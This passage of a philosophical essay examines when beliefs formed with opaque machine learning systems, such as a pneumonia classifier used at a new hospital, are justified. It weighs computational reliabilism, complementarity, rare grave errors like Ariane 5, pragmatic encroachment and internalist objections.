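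This argument improves the theory, though it changes nothing for a user who accepts every output. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that the software's accuracy still matters. They also acknowledge that Durán has more recently described the process as broader than the algorithm, but they complain that he has not worked out the consequences.

As a result, users need training, and somebody has to check that the training works. Users who can't evaluate the software themselves would also struggle to identify a trustworthy expert. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want *certifiers*, institutions that assess people and machines together according to recognised standards and under public scrutiny. Developers would have to give them a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the system's parts and how they interact, the problems the developers foresee, and what they have done about them. This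 requires some transparency, which Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilism cannot entirely avoid. They would also require a higher rate of true beliefs when more is at stake morally.

A certificate based only on results from the test hospital would not solve the doctor's problem, because the certifier would know no more about her patients than the developers do. A certifier could instead require a trial at the new hospital. Schmidt and Blatt mention methods like clinical trials as a further option, and for the doctor this may be the most important part of the proposal.

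### When doctor and classifier do better together

Ferrario and colleagues also assess people and software together. They propose *complementarity* as a reliability indicator. A person and an AI system achieve it on a set of cases if their joint error rate is lower than the error rate of either alone:

E(together) < the smaller of E(person) and E(AI)

Suppose the classifier at the new hospital is wrong on 14.6 percent of scans, and the doctors are wrong on 12 percent without it and 9 percent with it. The doctors and the classifier then achieve complementarity, with a gain of 3 percentage points.

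The proposal is meant especially for third parties such as patients and regulators. On this view, a patient is justified in believing a diagnosis that a doctor made with the classifier if and only if the way the doctor and the classifier work together is reliable. It can be reliable even if the classifier alone is not, provided that the doctor catches enough of the classifier's errors.

Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Nobody can improve on a perfect classifier, so a doctor who always accepted its labels would be perfectly reliable without complementarity. A doctor who is wrong 50 percent of the time and a classifier that is wrong 45 percent of the time achieve complementarity if together they are wrong 40 percent of the time, but they are still unreliable. Complementarity is also uncommon in practice. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more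 than 100 studies in which people with AI support often did better than people alone, but did not on average do better than both people alone and AI alone. For prediction tasks, the average effect was negative.

They also want to take account of what the improvement costs, which they express as

net gain = gain − λ × cost

where λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept per unit of cost. If using the classifier takes each doctor two extra minutes per scan and the hospital wants at least 1 point of improvement per minute, the net gain is 3 − 1 × 2 = 1 point. If it wants 2 points per minute, the net gain is −1, and the collaboration isn't worth the time. This affects whether a hospital should adopt the procedure, but a costly procedure can produce true beliefs just as often as a cheap one.

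A more basic limitation is that complementarity adds little evidence of reliability beyond the joint error rate. Researchers need that rate, along with the correct diagnoses, to establish complementarity, and the rate already measures the reliability of the joint process. A patient who knows that it is 9 percent learns little more about her own diagnosis from hearing that the doctor and the classifier each do worse alone. Complementarity may still help to predict how the procedure will perform at another hospital. If doctors at the test hospital did well because they caught the classifier's mistakes, the procedure may remain reliable even if the classifier is somewhat less accurate elsewhere. But they may have learned to recognise only the mistakes it makes at the test hospital.

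### Do indicators justify a belief or show that it is justified?

Schmidt and Blatt describe computational reliabilism as a hybrid theory. It includes external justification, which depends on whether the process is in fact reliable, and internal justification, which consists of the reasons a responsible person can give for thinking it is reliable. They consider this combination appropriate for a theory meant to help people decide which systems to trust.

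The role of the indicators is less clear. Durán first defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, but in his conclusion he writes that being reliable *means* that people have specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm with suitable indicators. In the abstract of another paper, he writes that we have justification "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators". Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence of reliability, not part of what reliability is.

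These statements suggest three readings, which give different verdicts on whether a belief is justified when there are no defeaters.

| The algorithm | Indicators are only evidence | Indicators alone justify | Reliability and indicators are both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, with good indicators | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Reliable, without them | Justified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
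| Unreliable, with good indicators | Unjustified | Justified | Unjustified |
| Unreliable, without them | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |

The developers, test scores, expert opinions and published debates can be the same in the world where the classifier is right about every child and the world where it is wrong about every child. If indicators alone justify beliefs, the doctor is equally justified in both worlds, even though the classifier is right 97 percent of the time in the first and 57 percent in the second. A theory that implies this is no longer a form of reliabilism, though an internalist might welcome the result.

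The reading on which both are required avoids this result and best fits the wording of Durán's definition. But suppose a student writes a classifier, loses all her notes and never tests it, and it is still right 97 percent of the time at every hospital. On this reading, nobody could get a justified belief from it. Reliabilists do not usually hold eyesight to this standard, since it justified people's beliefs long before anyone studied optics. A doctor who used the student's classifier without asking for any evidence would be careless, but on a reliabilist view her belief could still be justified, even though she formed it irresponsibly.

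Treating indicators as evidence is therefore the reading most consistent with reliabilism, and it allows that some indicators also help to *cause* reliability. Collecting data from many hospitals can make a classifier more accurate, and it also gives outsiders a reason to expect accuracy. A final test on held-out scans provides evidence without changing the classifier. In both cases, the doctor's belief is justified because the classifier is reliable, and the indicators help people find out whether it is.

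This reading also fits the two steps in Durán and Formanek's theory. A belief in the output needs only a reliable process to be justified, while a researcher who says a method shows the process to be reliable has to give reasons. The chain whose end they could not find then affects only our attempts to show that beliefs are justified. On this reading, however, computational reliabilism adds little to Goldman's account of what justification is. It contributes a description of the evidence people can use when they can't follow an algorithm's steps.

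Unfavourable indicators can still directly affect whether the doctor's belief is justified. Suppose she reads a report that the classifier failed at three hospitals with many heart failure patients, and she has no reason to think that hers is different. The report is then a defeater. If she continues to believe the labels, her beliefs are unjustified, even if the classifier works well at her hospital.

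## Rare grave errors and the level of reliability required

Learning that the classifier failed at three similar hospitals lowers anyone's estimate of how often it will be right. A single error barely changes that estimate, but if it is bad enough, people may stop believing the system altogether. Whether they should stop depends on how reliable a process must be to justify a belief, and on whether a success rate is the right thing to measure. Goldman did not specify the level, and Schmidt and Blatt consider the lack of a threshold one of two major flaws in computational reliabilism. They require at least that true beliefs outnumber false ones, and expect much higher rates in many uses.

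### The inspector who passes everything

Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, describes a factory where exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. Smith knows this, so he stamps all the widgets "OK" without checking them and is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector but is wrong three times in 1,000 because of untraceable noise. Yet it seems that only Jones can be justified in believing outright that a particular widget is fine. Smith is entitled only to be 99.9 percent confident. Adler concludes that a high share of true beliefs isn't enough for justification.

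Reliabilists have a partial answer. Jones's error rate is the same for good widgets as for defective ones, so in a typical thousand she wrongly rejects three good widgets and almost never passes the one defective widget. Her "OK" verdicts are therefore right 99.9997 percent of the time, more often than Smith's. Her "defective" verdicts are right only about one time in four, so Smith would win most of his bets. If we type processes by the evidence used, as Comesaña does, Jones's belief that a widget is fine comes from a more reliable process than Smith's.

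This explains why Jones does better, but not what is wrong with Smith, whose 99.9 percent reliability would pass almost any threshold. A reliabilist can accept that Smith's beliefs are justified but deny that they are knowledge, since he would have stamped a defective widget too. That answer is harder to accept for patients than for widgets. When a disease is rare, a program that always answers "no" is also right almost every time, but it misses everyone who is ill.

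### Humphreys's objection

In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, Paul Humphreys argued that the severity of an algorithm's errors matters as well as their number. An error can be too rare to change the success rate noticeably and still be so serious that the algorithm no longer provides a basis for knowledge. Humphreys called these *statistically insignificant but serious errors*. Suppose a face-recognition program has identified 9,990 of 10,000 suspects correctly. One more wrong match lowers its success rate from 99.90 to 99.89 percent, but it may send an innocent person to prison. Durán points out that forensic experts can tolerate such errors as long as DNA evidence provides a check. The problem becomes pressing when there is no DNA and the match is the main evidence.

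Humphreys gave no test for which errors are serious, and Durán leaves this to the relevant community of experts. An error might be serious because of what it reveals about the process. If a classifier confidently misses a case of pneumonia that any student would spot, radiologists learn that it doesn't use the features they thought it used. Reliabilists can easily account for this, because such an error is evidence of a lower success rate on untested cases. An error might also be serious because of the harm it does. Reliabilists have more difficulty accounting for this, since the harm doesn't affect how often the process is right.

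### Ariane 5

Durán's example is the maiden flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996, which ended in an explosion about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the cause to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The software in these units had to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, so the active unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit had done the same about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

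The calculation that failed on Ariane 5 served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart of the countdown after a late hold. On Ariane 4, the value being calculated could never grow large enough to cause the failure, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

Durán describes the software as reliable by the usual frequency standard, because it had worked on Ariane 4 and in all the testing for Ariane 5. He says the explosion was statistically insignificant but still destroyed the software's standing. But the Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. In 1992 the project had decided to use simulated units instead of real ones in the full flight simulations. When investigators ran the software with the actual flight's trajectory, it failed in the same way.

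So the error was rare only if we count Ariane 4 flights. On the flight path that Ariane 5 took, the software could be expected to fail every time. A reliabilist who judges it over Ariane 5 flights can say that it was unreliable from the start, just as the pneumonia classifier may be unreliable at the new hospital despite its record elsewhere. The wrong match in the forensic example is a better case for Humphreys's objection, which depends on the error being rare where people use the system.

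### Durán's defence

Durán responds to the objection by tracing each grave error to a fault in the reliability indicators and then setting out when people may continue to judge the algorithm reliable.

An indicator is *inadequate* if it supports reliability only in limited circumstances, as when a program designed for uncovered faces is used on people in surgical masks. It is *incorrect* if it is the wrong kind of evidence. Durán's example is the high score of the network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". An indicator can also be *missing*. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, as a drug user who shopped around for prescriptions because her pets' medicines were listed under her name, and no indicator covered that possibility.

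Durán also separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error is a sporadic fault in running the program, which engineers may be unable to reproduce. He calls a grave error of this kind *epistemic bad luck* and compares it to a wrong answer from a student who generally understands the subject. Such an error is no reason to stop considering the algorithm reliable. To find out whether an error was bad luck, people should run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same grave error comes up in independent runs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck and is probably systematic.

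He proposes a different remedy for systematic errors depending on how the indicator is faulty. When an indicator is inadequate, a context clause limits its support to the conditions in which it works. When it is incorrect, a defeater clause requires people to replace it. When it is missing, experts and users have to discover the gap through debate, which can override the other indicators.

### Running the network again

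The condition on bad luck works poorly for a trained network. A fixed classifier gives the same scan the same label, so an identical rerun repeats any mistake, whether the classifier mislabels one scan in a million or many thousands. Every error therefore counts as systematic, except those caused by faults in the hardware or in the running of the program. This is correct in the sense that the error comes from the network's learned parameters, but a systematic error can still be extremely rare. The condition also requires the reruns to be independent, which they aren't.

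Durán's wording allows runs on similar inputs as well as identical ones, which suggests a better test. Radiologists could collect 50 scans that resemble the mislabelled one and establish the correct readings. If the classifier is wrong about two of them, the error looks isolated, but if it is wrong about 40, it misreads the scans of a whole group of patients. But this test only measures the success rate over a narrow range of cases, so a reliabilist can use it without any special condition about luck.

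Asking a chatbot the same question again can mislead in the opposite direction. The chatbot that was right about two drugs in only 70 percent of runs will probably give the right answer if a user notices a wrong one and asks again. She may then dismiss the wrong answer as bad luck, although the chatbot will mislead three in ten of the people who ask.

A reviewer pointed out to Durán that some runs, such as the Ariane 5 launch, can't be repeated. He replied that the launch is better understood as a case of incorrect indicators. Yet the rocket carried two units with identical software, which amounts to a repeated run, and both failed for the same reason. The Inquiry Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. An identical backup protects well against those failures, but not against a mistake in the software that both units share.

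### Changes of context that nobody notices

Under the clause about context, an indicator supports an algorithm's reliability in a new context only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. If they aren't, people should suspend their judgement that the algorithm is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. Durán compares this to looking at a barn in fog. Our eyesight may be unreliable then, but we can wait for the fog to clear rather than give up on eyesight.

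This is sensible advice about masks, because everyone at a border crossing can see them. But the doctor at the new hospital may not know how many of her patients have heart failure, which misleads the classifier. If the clause describes when an indicator really gives support, it adds little to the requirement that the classifier be reliable where people use it. If the clause is advice, she can't follow it, because she doesn't know that she should suspend judgement.

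Even knowing about a change may not be enough. The Ariane engineers knew that the new rocket would follow a different course, but they didn't realise that this mattered to the alignment software. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board wanted suppliers to declare the limits of every critical device, so that others could compare them with the planned flight. Such declarations would make Durán's clause much more useful for conventional software, but nobody can write one for an opaque classifier without first finding out which changes affect it.

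The clause about defeaters resembles Goldman's condition for Jones, who ignored his parents' testimony about his memory. It lets a person keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available to her that would lead her to give up her belief in the output. For example, someone who classifies people as criminals by the distance between their eyes must stop once she has access to better measures based on theories of crime. The clause handles known faults well, but Durán adds that it doesn't require her to revise beliefs that the old indicator supported. This seems too lenient, because a hospital that discovers its classifier has been detecting portable scanners should recheck last month's diagnoses.

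Durán's remedy for missing indicators is debate among experts. He suggests that physicians should have checked Kathryn's medical history before acting on the flag. That would have protected her by improving the larger process in which a physician checks what the program reports, but it would not have made the program itself more accurate.

These measures mostly concern when people should keep *judging* an algorithm reliable. Plain reliabilists can reply to Humphreys more simply that a very rare error barely changes the success rate and so barely changes the justification. Anyone who finds this reply too quick needs to explain how the gravity of errors can affect justification itself.

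### Stakes and thresholds

*Pragmatic encroachment* would provide one. It is the view that practical or moral stakes can affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it. The usual examples are the bank cases, which Schmidt and Blatt retell. On a Friday, you plan to deposit a cheque but see long queues at your bank. You remember that it opens on Saturdays, so you drive home. In one version, you will pay a small fine if you are wrong, while in the other, failing to deposit the cheque would be disastrous. Your evidence is the same in both, but many people would say that you know the bank will be open in the first version and not in the second.

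Weatherson, in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, quotes a principle from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath that would explain this. Put roughly, you are justified in believing something only if it is rational for you to choose as though it were true. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the bank will be closed, and that queuing would cost you the equivalent of $10 in time. If the fine is $50, driving home costs you $1 on average, so you should go. If a missed deposit would cost you $100,000, driving home costs you $2,000 on average, and you should queue. More generally, it is rational to leave if

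probability that the bank will be open > 1 − (cost of queuing / cost of a missed deposit)

which gives a threshold of 80 percent in the first case and 99.99 percent in the second.

Schmidt and Blatt apply the idea to computational reliabilism. They argue that if encroachment is right, a process must produce a higher share of true beliefs to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. That share must be very high for the radiation map on their rescue robot, because a false belief could put the public and emergency workers in extreme danger. The user should also have more thorough reasons for thinking the process reliable when more is at stake. They add that there may have to be separate limits for false positives and false negatives, and for different social groups.

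### Equal accuracy, unequal costs

Setting a single minimum accuracy would not be enough. Suppose a hospital can choose between two classifiers, and 200 of every 1,000 patients it scans have pneumonia. We measure the harm from errors in arbitrary units.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 90 |
| False alarms | 90 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| "Pneumonia" labels that are correct | 190 of 280 (67.9%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
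| "No pneumonia" labels that are correct | 710 of 720 (98.6%) | 790 of 880 (89.8%) |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1 | 290 | 1,810 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 2 and a false alarm costs 5 | 470 | 230 |

Classifier A is far better under the first set of costs, which might apply if a missed patient could die and a false alarm means a few days of unnecessary antibiotics. Even treating all 1,000 patients without scanning anyone would have a total cost of 800, less than half that of following B. B is better under the second set, which might apply if doctors see every patient again the next day and so soon catch a missed case, while a positive label leads to an unpleasant invasive test.

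High stakes also don't raise the required probability for every belief. With the first set of costs, a doctor should give antibiotics whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1/21, or about 5 percent, so she should withhold them only if she is more than 95 percent sure that the patient doesn't have it. A "no pneumonia" label from A meets that standard, but one from B doesn't. The danger of missing a case therefore raises the probability required to act on the belief that a patient is well and lowers the probability required to act on the suspicion that she is ill.

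### The purist reply

*Purists* deny that stakes affect justification. On their view, the driver in the bank cases is equally justified both times, but she ought to make sure before she acts when a mistake would be disastrous. Leary argues that the cases can be explained in this spirit, since the stakes may give the driver a practical reason to withhold belief without making her belief epistemically worse. Purists also avoid an odd result, noted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Fantl and McGrath's *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, that two people with the same evidence and attitudes could differ in what they are in a position to know.

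Purism is in tension with the natural principle that a person who knows something can use it as a reason for what she does. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* considers two ways to keep this principle without accepting encroachment. The first is to say that the driver's knowledge still gives her a reason to go home, but the stakes defeat that reason. The second is to say that the reason stands, but acting on it would be a vice. The paper concludes that neither works. Purists may therefore do better to give up the principle, and the antibiotics example makes this easier to accept. The doctor should treat a patient who has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, though she would be wrong to believe that the patient has it. If it can be right to act without the belief, it is not so strange that a justified belief is sometimes not enough to act on.

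Encroachment also has trouble supplying the threshold that Schmidt and Blatt want. *Impurism, practical reasoning, and the threshold problem* rejects the proposal that a person's practical situation fixes how probable a proposition must be for her to know it. One belief can bear on several decisions. A doctor's belief that her patient doesn't have pneumonia may affect both whether she sends him home and which box she ticks in a hospital survey. It would be strange if her belief were justified while she filled in the survey and unjustified when she turned back to the patient.

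Reliabilists have a further reason to side with the purists. Justification comes in degrees on their theory, so they can state how often a label is right and let the person who has to decide weigh the consequences of an error. This also gives them a better answer to Humphreys. If one match in 10,000 is wrong and a wrong match sends someone to prison, a court may have good reason not to convict on a match alone. The police could still use the same program to decide whom to interview. The severity of the error is a reason not to use the program for a particular purpose, but it does not make the matches less reliable.

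### Moral justification

Some uses of a model may be morally wrong even if the model is accurate enough. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who act on the outputs of opaque models are implicitly reliabilists. They think reliabilism can be a good position on belief, so they consider many demands for explainable models misplaced. But they argue that high-stakes decisions about people also need moral justification, which reliability can't provide. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend.

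Smart and colleagues hold that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and that someone must be answerable for it. A prisoner can't tell COMPAS about extenuating circumstances. The score is based on how often people in a large group were arrested again, and it doesn't explain why this prisoner would be. Smart and colleagues therefore want institutions to put a "wrapper" of human procedures around a model's outputs, so that people can contest a result and hold the model's designers and users to account.

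This is a convincing argument about how courts should use such scores, but opacity is not really the source of the problem. A court could refuse to hear appeals against a simple points table that everyone understands, or allow a full appeal to a judge against an opaque model's score. Whether a prisoner can contest a score depends on the court's procedures, which the proposed wrapper would change. The argument also doesn't show that the judge's belief about the risk is unjustified, because the prisoner may be owed a hearing even if that belief is justified and true.

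Durán and Jongsma draw a similar limit in medicine. They hold that a justified belief in an algorithm's result is necessary but not sufficient for a physician to act on it. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once because the infection can kill. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. The choice between overtreating some babies and undertreating others also depends on values, so Durán and Jongsma want physicians to deliberate about it and to discuss treatment choices with patients where they can.

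They are right that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. Their claim that justified belief is *necessary* holds only if the belief is about the risk. A physician who gives the antibiotics needs good grounds for thinking that the baby's risk of sepsis is high enough to justify them, but she doesn't need to believe that the baby will develop it.

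## Internalist objections and the user without evidence of reliability

A physician can have good grounds for a belief because the process that formed it usually yields true beliefs, or because she can give good reasons for it. The best-known internalist objections to reliabilism describe people who have only one of these grounds.

### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980, Laurence BonJour introduced the hypothetical case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. This power leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has no vision of the President, only the belief. Simple reliabilism implies that the belief is justified, but BonJour disagrees because Norman has no reason to think it is true.

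BonJour also gave cases that are easier for reliabilists. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour* describes Samantha, who trusts the same power despite evidence that the President is somewhere else. Reliabilists can call that evidence a defeater, but Norman has no such evidence, so they need a different answer for him.

In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of it. Truetemp knows nothing about the device and never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

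*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (Sankey 2022) presents the case as an attack on process reliabilism, but Lehrer's verdict is about knowledge. According to *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, his target was the claim that a suitable connection with the world gives us knowledge "without our having any idea of that relationship". A reliabilist could therefore say that Truetemp's belief is justified but not knowledge, like the belief of someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment. But the clock was right by luck and Truetemp's device isn't, so the reliabilist would still have to explain what keeps Truetemp from knowing.

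A user of machine learning could be in much the same position as Norman. Suppose a man uploads his chest scan to a nameless website, which returns the word "pneumonia". The site uses a classifier that is right 97 percent of the time on scans like his, though nobody has ever tested it. He has no idea what produced the word, but he believes it. If BonJour is right about Norman, this man's belief is unjustified too, and a reliable process is not sufficient for justification even when the believer has no evidence against it.

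Some replies that work for Norman don't work for the man with the scan. Lyons holds that a belief that doesn't rest on other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", which develops through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's power presumably didn't develop that way, so Lyons can deny that his belief is justified. But the man infers his belief from a word he has read, so the requirement doesn't apply to him.

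Goldman suggested in 1992 that people judge beliefs by using mental lists of good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles telepathy and other suspect powers, so we call Norman's belief unjustified even when we are told that his power works. This is plausible psychology, but one person may group the website with medical tests and another with online quizzes. Their lists would explain why they disagree about the man, but we couldn't use the lists to decide who is right.

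*Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer's description of Truetemp leaves out too much. People who gain a new perceptual faculty normally go through a long and difficult period of adaptation. The paper argues that once readers imagine Truetemp going through this, they no longer think his beliefs are unjustified. That may be true, but someone who has spent months learning to use a faculty has had many chances to find out whether it works. An internalist could say that those months gave Truetemp the evidence he lacked in Lehrer's version.

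Reliabilists can also question BonJour's standard. He thinks it is irresponsible to accept a belief without any reason to think it true, and that an irresponsible belief can't be justified. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo replies that this relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. A reliabilist who separates justification from responsibility can agree that the man with the scan was careless and still count his belief as justified. This position is consistent, but many people will find it hard to accept when the man can't give any reason for his belief.

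### Two doctors and an evil demon

The *new evil demon problem* concerns people who have excellent reasons for their beliefs but form them through an unreliable process. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary, but a demon causes all her perceptual experiences, and there is no coffee cup where she seems to see one. Suppose her experiences, memories and reasoning are exactly like yours. She then seems no less justified than you are, even though her perception is wholly unreliable. If so, a belief can be justified without a reliable process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces the objection to work by Stewart Cohen and Lehrer in 1983 and 1984.

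The doctors in the two worlds described earlier are a more modest example of this case. They have the same evidence, but the classifier is right about children in only one of the worlds. In each world, the classifier labels a child's scan "pneumonia" and the doctor believes it. On an internalist view, the two doctors must be equally justified.

*Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* describes the intuition about Renée as a judgement of *sameness*. This matters for the doctors because two people are also the same in this respect if neither is justified. We count Renée's beliefs as justified because we assume that ours are and that hers are no worse. We can't assume that either doctor's belief is justified. They have a test on adults and a hope that children are similar, so an internalist may well conclude that neither has a justified belief about the child. The demon case therefore doesn't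 show that people are justified in believing untested models.

Goldman first replied, in 1986, by judging reliability in *normal worlds*, where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception is reliable in those worlds and clairvoyance isn't, so Renée's beliefs are justified and Norman's is not. Critics objected that on this view clairvoyance couldn't justify anyone's beliefs even in a world where it worked. The view also makes the general beliefs that define a normal world trivially justified. The case of the doctors raises a further difficulty, because people have no general belief about how accurate chest classifiers are on children, so both of the doctors' worlds could be normal.

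On Comesaña's *two-dimensional* version, from 2002, "justified" can mean that the process behind a belief is reliable in the actual world or that it is reliable in the believer's own world. Renée's perceptual beliefs are justified on the first reading but not on the second. We can say they are justified on the first because we assume that no demon is deceiving us, but either of the doctors' worlds might be the actual one. On the first reading, both doctors are justified if the classifier is in fact right about children, and neither is if it is wrong. This makes them equal, as the intuition requires, but nobody can say whether both are justified or neither is.

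In 1988 Goldman proposed calling a belief *strongly* justified if it comes from a reliable process, and *weakly* justified if it comes from an unreliable one but the believer is blameless. BonJour replied that Renée seems at least as justified as we are, and a weaker kind of justification doesn't capture that. We could count every blameless belief as weakly justified, including our own, but then a victim of brainwashing would be as justified as Renée.

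Other reliabilists deny that Renée's beliefs are justified but say that she has an excuse. Beddor illustrates this with a driver whose speedometer has just broken and shows 59 miles per hour when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone. He has broken the limit, but he isn't to blame. Cohen had argued that justification is normative and can't depend on circumstances a person couldn't know about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether an act is permissible is also a normative question, and we often excuse people for impermissible acts when they didn't know the relevant facts.

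The excuse is more convincing for the doctors than for Renée. It is strange to say that all her beliefs about the world around her are unjustified, but not that one person has a good instrument and another has a bad one that looks identical. Lyons tries to soften the verdict on Renée by noting that her further inferences can still be conditionally reliable. This doesn't help the doctor in the bad world, because she infers the diagnosis from the label, and that inference usually fails for children.

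*Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* argues that internalists want an account of subjective justification and externalists an account of objective justification, so Cohen's example doesn't refute externalism. On that view, much of the dispute about the two doctors is verbal, because both sides agree that the doctors have the same reasons and different error rates. But the distinction doesn't settle which kind of justification hospital staff should have before they rely on a classifier.

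### What counts as a defeater

Reliabilists can also reply that Norman's belief is defeated, as Goldman briefly suggested in 1986. Under Goldman's condition on defeat, a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. Norman could presumably have reflected that sudden convictions about a stranger's whereabouts usually turn out to be worthless. The man with the scan could have reflected in the same way on anonymous medical websites. Reliabilists can then agree with BonJour about both men without requiring anyone to have positive reasons.

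But Goldman's condition gives strange results in other cases. Suppose a superstitious doctor drops any belief about a patient once she works out that his age is a multiple of thirteen. Her arithmetic is reliable, and if she had done the calculation for a patient aged 52, she would have given up her belief that he has pneumonia. Under the condition, the calculation she never did defeats her belief, though it has nothing to do with pneumonia. Beddor's objections to the condition include counterexamples that rely on its "would have" clause in a similar way.

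Lyons and Beddor also point out that one defeater can defeat another. Suppose a journal reports on Monday that the classifier fails on heart failure patients, then withdraws the report on Tuesday because the researchers mixed up two files. A doctor who has read both the report and the withdrawal may go on believing the labels. But believing Monday's report and thinking no further is still a reliable process available to her, and it would have led her to stop. Goldman's wording needs to be changed to cover everything she has read.

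Some reliabilists prefer to change the process type. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alice sees a red vase, and a friend tells her it is white but lit by red lights. If she ignores him, her process is vision while disregarding a warning, which may be much less reliable than vision alone. The same could apply to classifiers. Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size receive warnings about their classifiers. At 70 of them the warning is right, and 68 percent of labels are correct. At the other 30 it is a false alarm, and 95 percent are correct. Doctors who ignore the warnings will be right 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 76 percent of the time.

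This explains how a false alarm can defeat a belief that comes from a good classifier. However, the 76 percent is an average over 100 hospitals. A reliabilist who uses it no longer judges the classifier by its deployment reliability at the doctor's own hospital, at least for doctors who have received a warning. The reliabilist needs a reason to count all 100 hospitals for those doctors but only the doctor's own hospital for everyone else.

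### Knowing that conditions have changed

The doctor at the new hospital knows that the developers tested the classifier somewhere else. This alone can't be a defeater, because every new patient differs from earlier ones in some way. To have a defeater, she also needs a reason to think that the difference matters. If 12 of the last 20 classifiers introduced at a new hospital fell below the accuracy she requires, she has a strong reason for doubt. If only one did, her reason is weak and may lower her justification without removing it.

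For chest classifiers, the published results give informed doctors such a reason. Some models lost a lot of accuracy after a move and others lost little, and a doctor with no local results can't tell which group hers belongs to. On reflection, she should suspend judgement about the label unless she has other evidence that it is right. This reflection is available to her in Goldman's sense because it requires only information she already has. The table is based on the assumptions that her information about the change is serious enough to defeat the belief and that nothing else offsets it.

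| What the doctor knows | Classifier at her hospital | Reliabilist verdict | Internalist verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the change | Reliable | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Knows about the change | Unreliable | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Doesn't know | Reliable | Justified | Depends on her evidence |
| Doesn't know | Unreliable | Unjustified | Same as the row above |

Reliabilists and internalists can therefore agree about informed doctors and disagree only about uninformed ones. The informed group is large, because most people who think carefully about deploying a model soon learn that its test scores may not carry over to new settings.

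Suppose the classifier is reliable at the new hospital, but the managers hide a report of its failures elsewhere. If reliabilism allows counterevidence to defeat justification, doctors who never see the report keep their justification, while a colleague who finds it loses hers. All misleading evidence can have this effect, but it seems wrong that a hospital could protect its doctors' justification by hiding evidence from them.

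Some philosophers hold that evidence a person *ought* to have had can also defeat her justification. A doctor who never opens safety notices would then be no better justified than one who has read them. Goldman's condition doesn't go this far, because it doesn't require people to gather new evidence. Reliabilists who accept this further kind of defeat would sometimes be stricter than internalists, who judge the negligent doctor only by the evidence she has.

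### What evidentialism would require

Evidentialism is often considered reliabilism's main rival. In Beddor's formulation, a person is justified in believing something at a given time if and only if her total evidence supports believing it then. Conee and Feldman hold that a person's ultimate evidence consists of her experiences, which makes their version internalist.

To meet this condition, a doctor who believes a label would need evidence that labels like it are correct for patients like hers. Local results would be best, but she could also use results from similar hospitals or medical knowledge about how pneumonia looks in children. She may have enough evidence to believe a label on an ordinary adult ward but too little to believe one on a child's scan. She can apply this condition, unlike the reliabilist one, without knowing how reliable the classifier is in deployment.

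But she has to know how strongly her evidence supports the label. Evidentialists often say that evidence *e* supports believing *p* when the probability P(*p* | *e*) is above some threshold. Suppose all she knows is that the classifier's accuracy on children is somewhere between 50 and 95 percent. If she gives every figure in that range equal weight, the chance that a label is correct is 72.5 percent. A colleague who expects children's lungs to look much like adults' could reasonably put it near 90 percent. The unlabelled scans can't show which of them is right, for the same reason that they couldn't show how accurate the classifier is.

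The evidentialist can't just let each doctor use her own probabilities. Beddor describes someone who starts out certain that space invaders are among us and that tin hats will protect him. Any evidence consistent with these beliefs leaves him just as certain, but it is absurd to say that the evidence supports them. The probabilities have to be *rational*, and evidentialists must then explain what makes them so.

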